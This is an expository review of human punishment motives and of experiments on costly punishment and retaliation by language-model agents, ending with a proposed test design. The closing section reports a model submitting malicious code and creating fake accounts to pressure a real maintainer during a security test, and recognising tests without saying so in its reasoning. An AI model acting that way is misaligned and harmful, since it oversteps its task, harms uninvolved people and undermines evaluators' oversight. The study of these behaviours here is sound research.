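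By the study's own definition, 11 people wanted revenge. If retribution requires a deliberate offence, none of those 11 qualifies, but 15 others might, or 39 if people can also want retribution on a stranger's behalf. Among the people who paid to punish, anywhere from 0 to 15 could have done so to deter. The total number motivated by deterrence could be larger, because someone who would punish only to deter, and who took the rules of a one-shot game literally, would never have paid and would be among the 873.

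The wording of the computer game makes its results harder to interpret. Participants read that the computer would decide whether the other player stole from them, so the instructions still described that player as stealing. Some participants may have blamed him for keeping the money. A neutral description, such as "the computer moves 20 pence", would give them less reason to blame him.

Adding a hidden version of the equality game would separate the motives better. The theft leaves both players with 50 pence, so punishment can't make the amounts more equal. Someone who punishes to deter would stop if the thief could never find out about the punishment, while someone who wants retribution would continue. Someone who wants to get ahead would also continue, so separating those last two motives requires a hidden version in which the computer, rather than the other player, moves the money.

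### The third-party game and doubts about the stakes

The third-party game is the only one in which the victim is somebody else, but it is also the one in which the thief ends up furthest ahead of the victim, by 40 pence compared with 20 in the disadvantage game. Claessens and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences people were responding to. The participant also has more money in this game, so the same fee is a smaller sacrifice.

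A second third-party game could solve most of this. Suppose the thief starts with 30 pence and his victim with 70, and the theft leaves both with 50. An observer who wants to enforce the rule against stealing should still punish the thief, but an egalitarian shouldn't, because the fine would leave the thief with 20 pence while the victim has 50.

Only 62 per cent of participants believed that their decisions affected real people. Claessens and colleagues argue that this matters little, since people tend to behave similarly in games with real and imaginary stakes. That may be true of average behaviour, but the strategies here depend on small differences between games, and someone who thinks nobody will gain or lose has less reason to notice them. The simplest check is to repeat the counts for the roughly 1,250 people who believed the set-up. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because the researchers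 asked about belief after the games, and someone who had just punished a stranger might prefer to think the stranger wasn't real.

### Mixed motives

*The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* estimates several motives at once, rather than sorting people into strategies, which assumes that each person has only one. Its two experiments, with 157 and 1,258 people, presented 100 situations in which an observer could punish an offender or help a victim. A model with seven motives fitted the choices best. In *Observing others give & take*, observers' punishment similarly depended on both the player's selfishness and inequality. In its two experiments, they punished selfish players 98 and 87 per cent of the time, but also punished generous players 36 and 22 per cent of the time.

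A mixture of motives can look exactly like a single one. Suppose the value of punishing, in pence, is

*V* = *r*·*H* + α·*G* − *c*

where *H* is 1 if the target deliberately harmed the participant and 0 otherwise, *G* is the number of pence by which punishment reduces her disadvantage, and *c* is the fee. She punishes if *V* is above zero. Let revenge be worth 6 pence to her (*r* = 6) and let α be 0.35. In the equality game, *V* is 6 − 10 = −4, so she doesn't punish. In the disadvantage game, punishing closes a gap of 20 pence, so *V* is 6 + 7 − 10 = 3, and she does. If she cares little about thefts from strangers, she fits the "avoid disadvantage" strategy perfectly, yet she would never have paid without the wish for revenge.

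The six games can't detect this. In the two-player games, the participant is behind only after the other player has deliberately taken her money, and the 2012 experiment by Raihani and McAuliffe has the same limitation. The study's main result, that inequality motivates more punishers than revenge does, is therefore less certain than the counts suggest. Some of the 129 people who seemed to avoid disadvantage, and some of the 136 egalitarians, may have punished because the other player got ahead by stealing, and would not have punished someone who got ahead by luck. A computer version of the disadvantage game would show how many. The woman in the example would not pay to punish in that version, because 7 pence is less than the fee.

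### The same people or different people

Only a within-person design, in which each participant faces every condition, can show how each person's punishment varies across conditions. Suppose 30 per cent of one group punish openly and 20 per cent of another group punish in secret. The share of people who would punish only openly could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent, because we don't know how many of the secret punishers would also have punished openly.

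Within-person designs also need fewer participants. If people's spending in two conditions correlates at .5, 100 people who face both conditions give as precise a comparison as 400 people who each face only one.

The drawback, as in the trust game, is that participants can see what the researchers are varying. They may change their answers to seem consistent, or because they think the difference is supposed to matter. Earlier games can also affect later ones. A participant annoyed by a theft in the disadvantage game may still be annoyed when the computer takes her money.

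Claessens and colleagues put the games in a random order for each person, which prevents such effects from favouring any one game on average. The effects still remain in each person's pattern of choices, which is a problem when the aim is to classify individuals. For example, someone who becomes stricter halfway through will fit either no strategy or the wrong one.

In a large within-person experiment, researchers can analyze the first game each participant plays as a between-person experiment, which avoids order and contrast effects. About 335 of the 2,010 participants will have played any given game first, before they could compare it with another. If the differences between games in these first decisions are similar to those in the full data, order and contrast probably aren't producing them. Researchers can also repeat a few decisions later in the session to estimate the error rate directly,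 instead of assuming it or inferring it from the model.

If including a hidden condition would make the study's purpose obvious to participants, researchers can assign each participant to a single level of secrecy and vary everything else within participants. They can still measure how each person responds to intention and inequality, but they have to compare groups to measure the effect of secrecy.

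### When subtraction misleads

Deterrence can be measured as open punishment minus hidden punishment, and retribution as hidden punishment for a person's choice minus hidden punishment for a computer's choice, but only if each motive adds the same amount regardless of the others. This assumption fails for the woman who valued revenge at 6 pence and closing the gap at 7, because she punishes when she has both reasons and never when she has only one. Removing either the offence or the gap stops her punishing, so subtraction would attribute all of her punishment to revenge and also all of it to inequality.

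Subtracting hidden punishment from open punishment can even give a negative estimate of deterrence. According to the supplementary materials for *Why do we punish?* (2022), participants in one experiment punished more when the punishment was hidden than when it was open. Perhaps they were uncomfortable being identified as the cause of someone's loss, which would mask any wish to deter. The effect appeared only when a single member of the group could punish, so an experimenter who had tested only the version in which every member could punish would have reached a different conclusion.

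Experiments on the effects of punishment indicate that such interactions may be common. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the public goods game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. The effect of allowing punishment ranged from a 43 per cent gain in players' earnings to a 44 per cent loss. Punishment was more effective in longer games, but the size of the improvement depended on whether players could communicate. The study measured the effects of punishment rather than people's motives, but there is little reason to expect motives to depend on the conditions in a simpler way.

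Few laboratories can run 360 conditions, but eight are enough to cross the three changes that matter most here: whether the target learns of the punishment, whether he or a computer caused the participant's loss, and whether he ends up level with her or ahead. A participant motivated only by deterrence should punish in the two conditions where the target caused the loss deliberately and will learn of the punishment. One motivated only by retribution should punish in all four conditions where he caused the loss deliberately, and one motivated only by inequity aversion should punish in all four where he ends up ahead. A participant who punishes only when the target both caused the loss deliberately and ended up ahead should do so in two conditions, which differ only in whether he learns of the punishment.

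## What experiments have found about punishment by language models

Researchers have a language model play one of these games by putting the rules and the other players' choices into a prompt (the text the model responds to) and asking for a decision. They can collect hundreds of thousands of decisions this way, but a thousand "agents" built on one model are more like one person answering a thousand times than a thousand people. A model also can't spend its winnings, so a fee for punishing should discourage it only if it tries to protect its score, often because the researchers told it to.

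### Punishing unfair splits

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults in a one-shot third-party game. One player splits 30 points with another and keeps between 15 and 20. An observer has 10 points and can pay a fee of 0 to 9 points to take away everything the first player kept. Each observer judged 60 splits, each by a new pair of players. For each model, the researchers created 1,017 agents, each with the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant.

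All four models punished more than people did. At an average split and fee, the odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models mostly accepted 15:15 splits but punished 16:14 splits about as readily as 20:10 splits.

The fee also had less effect on the models' decisions. In the table, the first column shows how closely punishment followed the unpleasant feelings that observers reported before deciding. The second shows how a higher fee affected punishment, on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative numbers mean that a higher fee discouraged it.

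| | Unpleasant feelings and punishment (correlation) | Effect of a higher fee |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.73 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | +0.14 |

The two models that responded to the fee most like people, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four models, punished more when the fee was higher, which none of the five motives predicts.

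Inequity aversion doesn't easily explain the sudden rise in punishment at 16:14. Punishing that split leaves the two players with 0 and 14 points, which widens the gap between them from 2 points to 14. The observer's own position also hardly changes, since she trails the first player by 5 points at 15:15 and by 6 at 16:14. Spite doesn't fit either, because a spiteful observer would punish equal splits too.

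Deterrence, retribution and the expressive motive could each explain the punishment, because the first player always chose the split himself, he would presumably notice losing everything, and the observer had no other way to object. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the models may be applying a learned rule that unfairness deserves punishment, with little regard for the details.

A model could learn such a rule from descriptions of these experiments in its training data. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that inducing sadness or disgust made most models refuse more unfair offers in a one-shot ultimatum game, as it does with people. The paper's explanation is that the models' training data probably describe this effect, because the game is so widely studied. In addition, any of the five motives could explain a refusal in an ordinary ultimatum game.

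A model's stated reasons don't establish which motive led it to punish. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) includes DeepSeek-V3's explanation for paying $5 to punish a player who kept $18 and gave away $12. The stated aims were to "correct this imbalance", which sounds like inequity aversion, and to "reinforce fairness", which sounds more like deterrence. The explanation also mentions the model's "high moral identity", presumably a trait of the character that the researchers had asked it to play.

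### Asking models how they feel

Liu and colleagues repeated their game without the questions about feelings, and punishment fell. The questions raised punishment more in three of the models than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people. The researchers take this as causal evidence that models use something like emotion to make decisions.

A simpler explanation is that once a model has written a strongly negative rating, the rating becomes part of the text it is continuing, and punishing fits that text better than accepting. Asking the question also suggests that the split is a reason to be upset, and the personality scores in the prompt, which included a measure of emotional reactivity, may have strengthened that suggestion. Liu and colleagues gave some people sums to solve instead, which rules out the possibility that answering any question makes people punish more, but doesn't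 rule out either of these explanations for the models.

Nobody in the game received the ratings, so the experiment did not test whether models punish to communicate. In Philippsen and colleagues' study, emojis reduced people's punishment only when the partner would see them, so a comparable test for models would need to let the offender read the complaint.

### Rewards as an alternative

Models look much less punitive when they can also reward other players. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a public goods game in which players could pay either to punish or to reward one another. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while the models' ratios ranged from 0 to 0.88.

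This preference for rewards is consistent with the results of Liu and colleagues, whose observers could only punish or do nothing, and it supports Raihani and Bshary's warning that games with few options exaggerate punishment. It is also weak evidence against retribution as a motive, since a reward can encourage better behaviour but can't make an offender suffer for what he did. But training that makes models agreeable could produce the same preference, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* leaves open whether the models understand deterrence.

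### Private punishment by simulated people

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate people in a third-party game. A "Helper" has $10 that he could share, but the researchers programmed him to keep it all. An agent watches and can pay $2 to take $6 from him. The agent then meets a new partner, who decides how much money to entrust to it.

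In the public condition, where the partner knows whether the agent punished the Helper, 64.8 per cent of agents punished, compared with 48.9 per cent in the private condition, where the partner doesn't know. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to concern for reputation. This is plausible, because partners entrusted about 50 per cent of their money to punishers and 41 per cent to non-punishers. Cross and colleagues attribute the punishment in the private condition to a strong intrinsic motivation to enforce fairness.

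That second conclusion doesn't follow, because the researchers hid the punishment from the agent's next partner but not from the Helper. An agent could still have wanted to teach him a lesson or show disapproval. The Helper also had $10 more than the person he had refused to share with, and the fine reduced that gap to $4, which would appeal to an agent that disliked inequality. And because every Helper was selfish, we can't tell whether the agents would have punished a generous one just as often.

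To show that the remaining punishment was intrinsic, the researchers would have needed to keep the fine secret from both the partner and the Helper. They would also have needed a comparison condition in which the Helper shared his money or a computer withheld it.

The 48.9 per cent also depends partly on the prompts. Cross and colleagues gave each agent a background and personality, and asked it to describe its approach to fairness and to making money. Without these personas, every agent punished. Different personas might have produced a very different rate. The researchers offer their result as a prediction about people, which an experiment with people could test. The result is much weaker evidence about what GPT-4o would do without a persona.

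### Whom models punish and whether they hit back

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested versions of one model, Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). They played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with the same 20 tokens and 0.4 return as in the Zurich experiment. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target.

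| Model size (billions of parameters) | Extra punishment received per token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and punishment given next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones. Only the largest clearly punished low contributors more, as people in Zurich had. The pattern was unstable, since the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in the first round but high contributors more over the whole game. Some of these results may reflect the models' poor understanding of the game rather than any motive.

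Teo reads the last column as showing that the models didn't retaliate, but they may have had no information on which to base retaliation. The punishment prompt printed in the paper lists only what each player contributed in the current round, not whether anyone punished the model in the previous round, and players never learned who had punished them. If the models saw only this prompt, a correlation near zero is weak evidence about whether they would retaliate if they could.

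Teo also compared how much the models contributed when the same sanction had different names: "punishment", "deduction", "fee" and "points". With the 14-billion-parameter model, final-round contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens under "points" to 10.7 under "punishment". With the 7-billion-parameter model, they ranged from 12.6 under "punishment" to 16.0 under "fee". No name consistently raised or lowered contributions. Teo did not compare how much the models punished under each name. That could have been a useful test of the expressive motive, because a new name changes what the act expresses without changing what it does to the target.

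Teo adds that the models' choice of targets also changed considerably with the wording. An agent that cared only about the offender's loss should have punished the same people whatever the sanction was called. In models this small, though, sensitivity to wording could be noise. The software also recorded zero punishment whenever it couldn't read an answer, so the models may have punished more than the data show.

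### Reasons agents give in repeated games

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, collected written reasoning from four larger models in a ten-round public goods game with punishment. All players could see who had punished whom. In the first round of one game, Mixtral wrote that it would not punish because doing so might start a cycle of retaliation. DeepSeek-V3 called spending 1 token to take 3 from a low contributor "a worthwhile investment". Qwen decided against a heavier punishment, but wrote that it aimed to show it might punish later.

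All of these reasons are strategic, but the researchers had told the agents that their sole objective was to maximise their own score, and had asked them to decide whether punishment was a worthwhile way to enforce cooperation. An agent that followed these instructions had no reason to mention revenge, even if it might have done so without them.

The agents also knew that the game would end after round ten. In one final round, Qwen complained that the others had punished it heavily even though it contributed about as much as they did. It then contributed nothing, because there was no future cooperation or punishment left to influence. Madmoun and Lahlou describe this kind of collapse in contributions as common. It shows that the agents could consider the end of the game when deciding what to contribute. To tell whether they punished strategically, we would need to know whether they also stopped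 punishing in the final round.

Other models seem not to respond to the end of a game. Teo's 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but usually didn't contribute less when told that it was playing the last round. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-3 models behaved the same in one-off and repeated encounters, including when they chose how harshly to punish someone for breaking an agreement. If a model behaves the same whether or not it will meet the other player again, its punishment in a one-shot game can't show that it has a motive other than deterrence.

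Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents send the group a single word before each round. Average contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. Higher contributions raise a group's earnings, so the fall must have come from punishment. The researchers suggest that other agents exploited and punished those who signalled cooperation. The reported earnings need checking, because in a version with a higher return, agents who could send a word contributed everything, which should have earned each of them 800 tokens over ten rounds, but the reported average is 480. The agents also sent their words before anyone had contributed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a complaint can replace a fine.

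### Hiding the punisher

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying what the target knows. Groups of five agents elected a manager, who could fine or reward the others. Under one rule, everyone saw each fine and the manager's reason for it. Under another, only the target saw them. Under a third, the target saw that it had lost tokens but didn't learn who had taken them or why.

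The loss was therefore always visible to the target, so this isn't hidden punishment in Crockett and colleagues' sense. The published comparison also covers broken promises, not how often managers punished. When punishment was anonymous, Grok 3 broke 4.3 per cent of its promises, GPT-4o 2.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 2.0 per cent. When everyone could see the punishment, they broke none. These small differences may be due to chance, since there were only five runs per condition and no estimates of uncertainty.

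Some uses of punishment in the experiment were openly strategic. Claude warned other agents about punishment in 13 private messages, all sent while it was campaigning to become manager. It is less clear that punishment changed any agent's behaviour. Grok contributed something in 16 per cent of cases without a manager and in every case with one. This could be deterrence, but the groups with managers could also talk, and in a separate comparison without managers, talking alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent. In Teo's game, the option to punish slightly reduced final-round contributions at every model size. Even if punishment doesn't deter other models, an agent could still be using it strategically, because whether retaliation is strategic depends on what the agent believes.

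### Newer models and missing tests

Most of the models in these punishment experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence for newer ones is indirect. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each agent apologise, and asked whether it would cooperate next. When one agent had exploited the other and then apologised, the victim cooperated in about 76 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 4.8, 66 per cent with GPT-5.5, 46 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21 per cent with Mistral Large 3. Without an apology, Claude's rate fell to 46 per cent.

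A victim that defects may be retaliating, but defecting also earns it a higher score in that round whatever the other agent does. It may just want the higher score, or expect the other agent to defect again. The agents also chose whether to apologise, so the cases with and without apologies may differ in other ways. To separate retaliation from self-interest, an experiment would need to let the victim lower the offender's score by giving up some of its own.

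The table compares the five experiments that allowed fines and come closest to the designs used with people.

| Experiment | Future contact | What the target knows | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Always one-shot | Not varied | None |
| Cross and colleagues | A new partner, who may or may not know about the punishment | Not varied | None |
| Teo | Varied for contributions, not punishment | Never who punished | None |
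| Madmoun and Lahlou | Ten rounds with a known end | Always who punished | One word before contributing |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Same group for twenty rounds | Always the loss, but not always the punisher or the reason | Before contributing |

None of the five studies compared a deliberate offence with the same outcome produced by a computer, varied inequality separately from the offence, or completely hid a fine from its target. Of the experiments with language models described here, only the one by Chan and colleagues used an impunity game, and it tested GPT-3 models, which are much less capable than those of 2026.

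Incidents outside the laboratory can't fill these gaps. Suppose a volunteer who maintains software rejects an agent's code, and the agent publishes an attack on him. The agent might be trying to warn other maintainers, change his mind, damage his reputation in return, or simply object. It might also be following its operator's instructions or imitating angry posts in its training data. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what the agent would have done if neither he nor any other maintainer could see the post, or if an automatic filter had rejected the code.

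## Testing whether an AI agent's retaliation is strategic or intrinsic

An experimenter can use the same comparisons with an AI agent that work with people, and repeat them thousands of times at little cost. But a language model was probably trained on text about these games, has no use for money, and tends to pursue whatever goal is in its instructions. A good experimenter deals with these problems before varying anything else.

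### The agent and its goal

The first step is to hold constant everything that defines the agent: the exact model version, sampling settings, tools, memory and standing instructions. If any of these changes between conditions, it could explain a difference in punishment. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open models in several economic games. Giving the agents a self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in two of the models. In one of those two, just asking the agent to reason step by step before answering cut cooperation by 99 percentage points.

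The agent's goal should be a task that doesn't involve the other player, such as checking as many customer records as possible. If the agent is told to maximise a score, it disobeys by choosing costly punishment in a one-shot game. Telling it to make sure everyone is treated fairly comes close to ordering it to punish.

### A resource worth keeping

The agent also needs something to lose. If it spends one unit on each record it checks, a fee of 9 units means it can check nine fewer records, which affects its goal in a way that points in a game may not. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that multiplying the penalties in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10 had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the choices of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This wasn't necessarily a mistake by the model, because multiplying every penalty leaves the best choice the same, but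 it is a reason not to assume that the numbers in a prompt matter to a model.

The experimenter can test whether a fee would deter the agent from retaliating by offering it useless purchases at various prices. An agent that spends 9 units on a useless purchase won't be deterred by a 9-unit fee.

The target's loss must not help the agent with its task. If the experimenter ranks the two agents against each other, for example, taking units from the target is ordinary competition. The target's ability to take more from the agent later also should not depend on how many units it has. If it did, even a secret fine could protect the agent by weakening the target.

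### A taking game in plain words

The agent starts with 91 units and the target with 68. The target can take 23 units from the agent, which leaves the agent with 68 and the target with 91. The agent can then spend 9 units to remove 31 of the target's, which leaves the agent with 59 and the target with 60.

These numbers are deliberately unusual, because round sums and fines of three times the fee appear in many published experiments. The wording should also be neutral, so the target "moves" units rather than "steals" them, and the agent "removes" units rather than "punishes". Labels can change behaviour greatly. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three larger models cooperated 89 to 100 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma whose actions were called Cooperate and Defect. When the researchers renamed the actions Circle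 and Square and changed nothing else, cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 per cent. In six randomly generated dilemmas with the neutral labels, it ranged from 0 to 39 per cent.

Experimenters can't rely on a single wording, however neutral it looks. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order in which two actions were listed cut one model's cooperation by 58 points. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports significant differences in cooperation between plain, moralised and risk-focused descriptions of the same payoffs. So the experimenter should write perhaps twenty versions of the game, with different cover stories, numbers and orders of options, and use all of them in every condition.

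The agent should respond to choices that the target actually made. The experimenter can collect these choices from another model in advance, as Crockett and colleagues did with their trustees.

### The facts to vary

| Fact | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Future contact | Ten more rounds with the same target | No more rounds |
| What the target learns | It receives a notice of the removal | It receives no notice |
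| Cause of the loss | The target chose to move the units | A computer moved them on a fixed schedule |
| Relative payoffs | The target ends ahead, 91 to 68 | The two end level at 68, because the target started with 45 |

All removals should come from a reserve that the target can't see and that is used for work done after the target's run has ended. Open and hidden punishment then differ only in whether the target is notified.

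Crossing the four facts gives 16 conditions, and the experimenter should add a baseline where nobody moves any units. At 400 runs per condition, the experiment takes 6,800 runs, which is manageable with AI agents but would be a burden with human participants.

In the repeated version, the target must have no way to remove the agent's units in return, or fear of revenge could hide a wish to deter. The agent should also get only one chance to punish, straight after the first loss, so that it can't delay the decision. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, the agent that declined to punish for fear of starting a feud also planned to watch the next few rounds for a pattern of free-riding before deciding. An experimenter who looked only at the first round would have wrongly concluded that the agent had no interest in deterrence.

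### A private refusal and a message

Two additions help to interpret the main game. The first is a private impunity game, in which the target offers the agent a small share of some units in some runs and an equal share in others. An agent that refuses the small shares but never removes a target's units may object to unfairness but be unwilling to do harm.

The second addition lets the agent send the target a free message, whether or not it removes any units. If the agent then punishes less, this would suggest, as with people, that some of the punishment was a way of objecting or teaching a lesson. Having the agent write a message that nobody receives would test for venting.

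### Checking what the agent understands

The agent's choices are informative only if it knows who will learn what. The experimenter can ask it whether it will meet the target again, whether the target will find out about a removal, who else will find out, and how many units each side would have after the removal. Asking these questions in separate runs keeps the answers from influencing the decision.

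An agent that answers correctly can work out a fact, but it may still ignore that fact when it acts, as Teo's largest model usually did with the final round.

A better check is to offer the agent something whose value depends on the fact it was told. To check whether the agent uses what it knows about the future, the experimenter can sell it a shield that blocks the target's moves in later rounds. The shield is worthless when there are no later rounds, so an agent that still buys it just as often isn't using that knowledge. To check whether the agent uses what it knows about what the target will learn, the experimenter can sell it a request to return the units, printed on the notice of removal. In the hidden condition the target gets no notice, so it won't see the request.

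The experimenter should also count unreadable replies separately from decisions not to punish.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent passes these checks and produces the following invented results. Each condition has 400 runs, 20 for each of 20 wordings. The target finishes ahead whenever units have moved, and in the last condition both sides keep what they started with.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent punishes | Drop from the row above |
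|---|---|---|
| Open and repeated | 60% | – |
| Open and one-shot | 45% | 15 points |
| Hidden and one-shot | 30% | 15 points |
| Hidden and one-shot, computer caused the loss | 12% | 18 points |
| Hidden and one-shot, no loss | 5% | 7 points |

The first 15 points are strategic, since the agent punishes more when it will deal with the target again.

The next 15 percentage points could be strategic or intrinsic. A target that learns it was punished may treat other agents better later, so the agent may still be trying to influence it. Or the target's knowing may be a goal in itself. An experimenter can separate these motives more easily with software than with people, by telling the target only just before it shuts down for good, when the knowledge can't change anything. If the agent still punishes in 45 per cent of runs, the 15 points count as intrinsic. If the rate falls to 30 per cent,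 they were strategic.

The 18 points are the evidence for intrinsic retaliation. The target won't return and won't find out, yet the agent punishes more often when the target chose to take the units. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/400 + 0.12 × 0.88/400) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 points either way, so the plausible range runs from 12.5 to 23.5 points.

The 7 points are neither strategic nor intrinsic retaliation, because the target did nothing. The agent may dislike being behind, or it may react to any loss by using whatever option it has. Repeating the computer condition with the two sides level at the end would help show which explanation is right. The remaining 5 per cent is also neither kind of retaliation, and could come from spite, misreadings or a habit of using any option on offer.

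The margin of 5.5 points covers only chance differences between runs with these 20 wordings. If the true difference varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin for wordings in general is about 7 points. Adding wordings would shrink the part of the margin that comes from this variation, but adding runs with the same wordings wouldn't.

A punishment rate also means something different for a single model than for a group of people. When 30 per cent of people punish, they may be the same people every time. When one model punishes in 30 per cent of runs across 20 wordings, it may punish in about 30 per cent of runs under each wording, or it may always punish under six and never under the other 14. The experimenter should therefore publish the rate for each wording, because a model that punishes under only six may be reacting to something in those six.

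### Why the order of removal matters

The conditions in the table remove future contact first, then the target's knowledge of the punishment, then its responsibility for the loss. The drop in punishment attributed to each factor can depend on this order. Suppose the agent punishes in 32 per cent of runs when the game is repeated but the punishment is hidden. Hiding the punishment first then lowers the rate by 28 points (from 60 to 32), and removing future contact lowers it by only 2 more (from 32 to 30). In the original order, each of these two changes lowered it by 15 points.

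Either order is valid. Deterrence needs both facts, so removing either one removes the reason to punish. Reporting the 30 points together is safer than attributing half to each fact.

The result of the computer control depends even more on the order in which the controls are applied. Suppose that in the open, repeated game the agent punishes in 16 per cent of runs when a computer caused the loss. Responsibility then seems to account for 44 percentage points (60 minus 16), compared with 18 in the hidden, one-shot game. The larger figure includes deterrence, because the agent has no reason to deter a target that made no choice. To measure intrinsic retaliation, the experimenter has to remove the prospect of influence first, and then compare how often the agent punishes when the target chose to cause the loss with how often it punishes when a computer caused it.

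### Textbook games and human answers

A model may recognise the taking game despite the odd numbers. Showing it the instructions in a separate run and asking which experiment they resemble may not show whether recognition affects its choices. Bin Tareaf asked this kind of question, and the answers predicted none of the models' behaviour, so a model that can't name the game may still play it the way it is usually played.

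A stronger check is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes a bad one. Bin Tareaf did this with an ultimatum game over 100 points in which a responder who refused received 40, so a responder who wanted the most points should refuse anything below 40. Only one of the twelve models put its threshold there. Another, Qwen3-32B, refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, close to where people usually start accepting in the ordinary game. It seems to have copied the human threshold, even though refusing 33 or 37 would have earned it more points.

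In the taking game, the experimenter can raise the fee for punishing until the agent stops, then repeat this with units that are worth more or less to the agent's task. An agent that weighs retaliation against its goal should stop at a lower fee when each unit is worth more. If it always stops at the ratio of fee to fine usual in published experiments, it is more likely to be imitating them.

Imitation doesn't rule out intrinsic retaliation, because an agent that had learned vengefulness from human writing and applied it to every new situation would still fit the definition. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test how far such a pattern extends, by fitting a statistical model of an agent's behaviour to some descriptions of a decision and testing its predictions on a description left out. An experimenter could do the same with the 18-point difference,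 using stories about shared storage, meeting rooms or delivery slots.

### Reluctance to harm and borrowed goals

Developers train models to avoid harming others, so an agent that never punishes may still have a motive to. Such training can also shrink the differences between conditions. For example, punishment rates of 30 and 12 per cent in two conditions might have been 60 and 24 per cent without it. Teo found that instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised first-round contributions to a public good and had a larger effect than model size, sampling temperature or the framing of the game. Experimenters can also test the untuned model if it is available, though it may understand the rules less well.

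The experimenter can also test directly whether the agent is reluctant to harm the target, by paying it 9 units to remove the target's units instead of charging it 9. An agent that refuses even when paid is probably unwilling to harm the target, so its restraint in the main game is weak evidence about whether it has a motive to retaliate.

Instructions can create a motive as well as suppress one. The experimenter should therefore repeat the main comparison without any persona and with several goals, including one that makes units more important and one that makes them irrelevant. The rate of punishment will probably change. If the agent punishes the target's choice more than the computer's only when the instructions mention fairness, the retaliation comes from the instructions.

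### Doubts about secrecy

An agent can't verify a promise that the target will never find out, so doubt can distort its results, as it does people's. If the agent acts as if the promise has a one-in-five chance of failing, the 15-point gap between open and hidden punishment may be only four fifths of a true gap of 18.75 points. The other 3.75 points would be strategic punishment that remains in the hidden condition. In that case, if the target's knowledge doesn't affect punishment when a computer caused the loss, only about 14 of the 18 points are intrinsic.

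The experimenter can check whether the agent doubts that its punishment will stay secret by asking it, in separate runs, how likely the target is to find out. Another version can make discovery impossible by permanently shutting the target down before the agent decides, while the target's reserve still pays for its unfinished work. If the agent punishes as often in this version as in the ordinary hidden condition, doubts about secrecy can't explain much of the punishment.

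### Knowing that it is a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave as it thinks the testers want. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied this problem after an incident in July 2026, when it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the task and affected real people or organisations. The follow-up used a method that would also suit a study of retaliation, although the model's behaviour here wasn't retaliation.

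In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment before the model submitted its code. They added up to 16 facts to the summary of its work so far, indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. The added facts didn't reduce the attacks, and with all 16 the model still attacked in all 25 runs. About four facts were enough, though, for the model to say more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

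Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in its written reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45 per cent. The question may have prompted some of that suspicion, but an experimenter who read only the reasoning could have missed a lot of it. Newer Anthropic models tried to deliver malicious code in 1 per cent of runs or fewer, compared with 60 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models were also more likely to suspect a test, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

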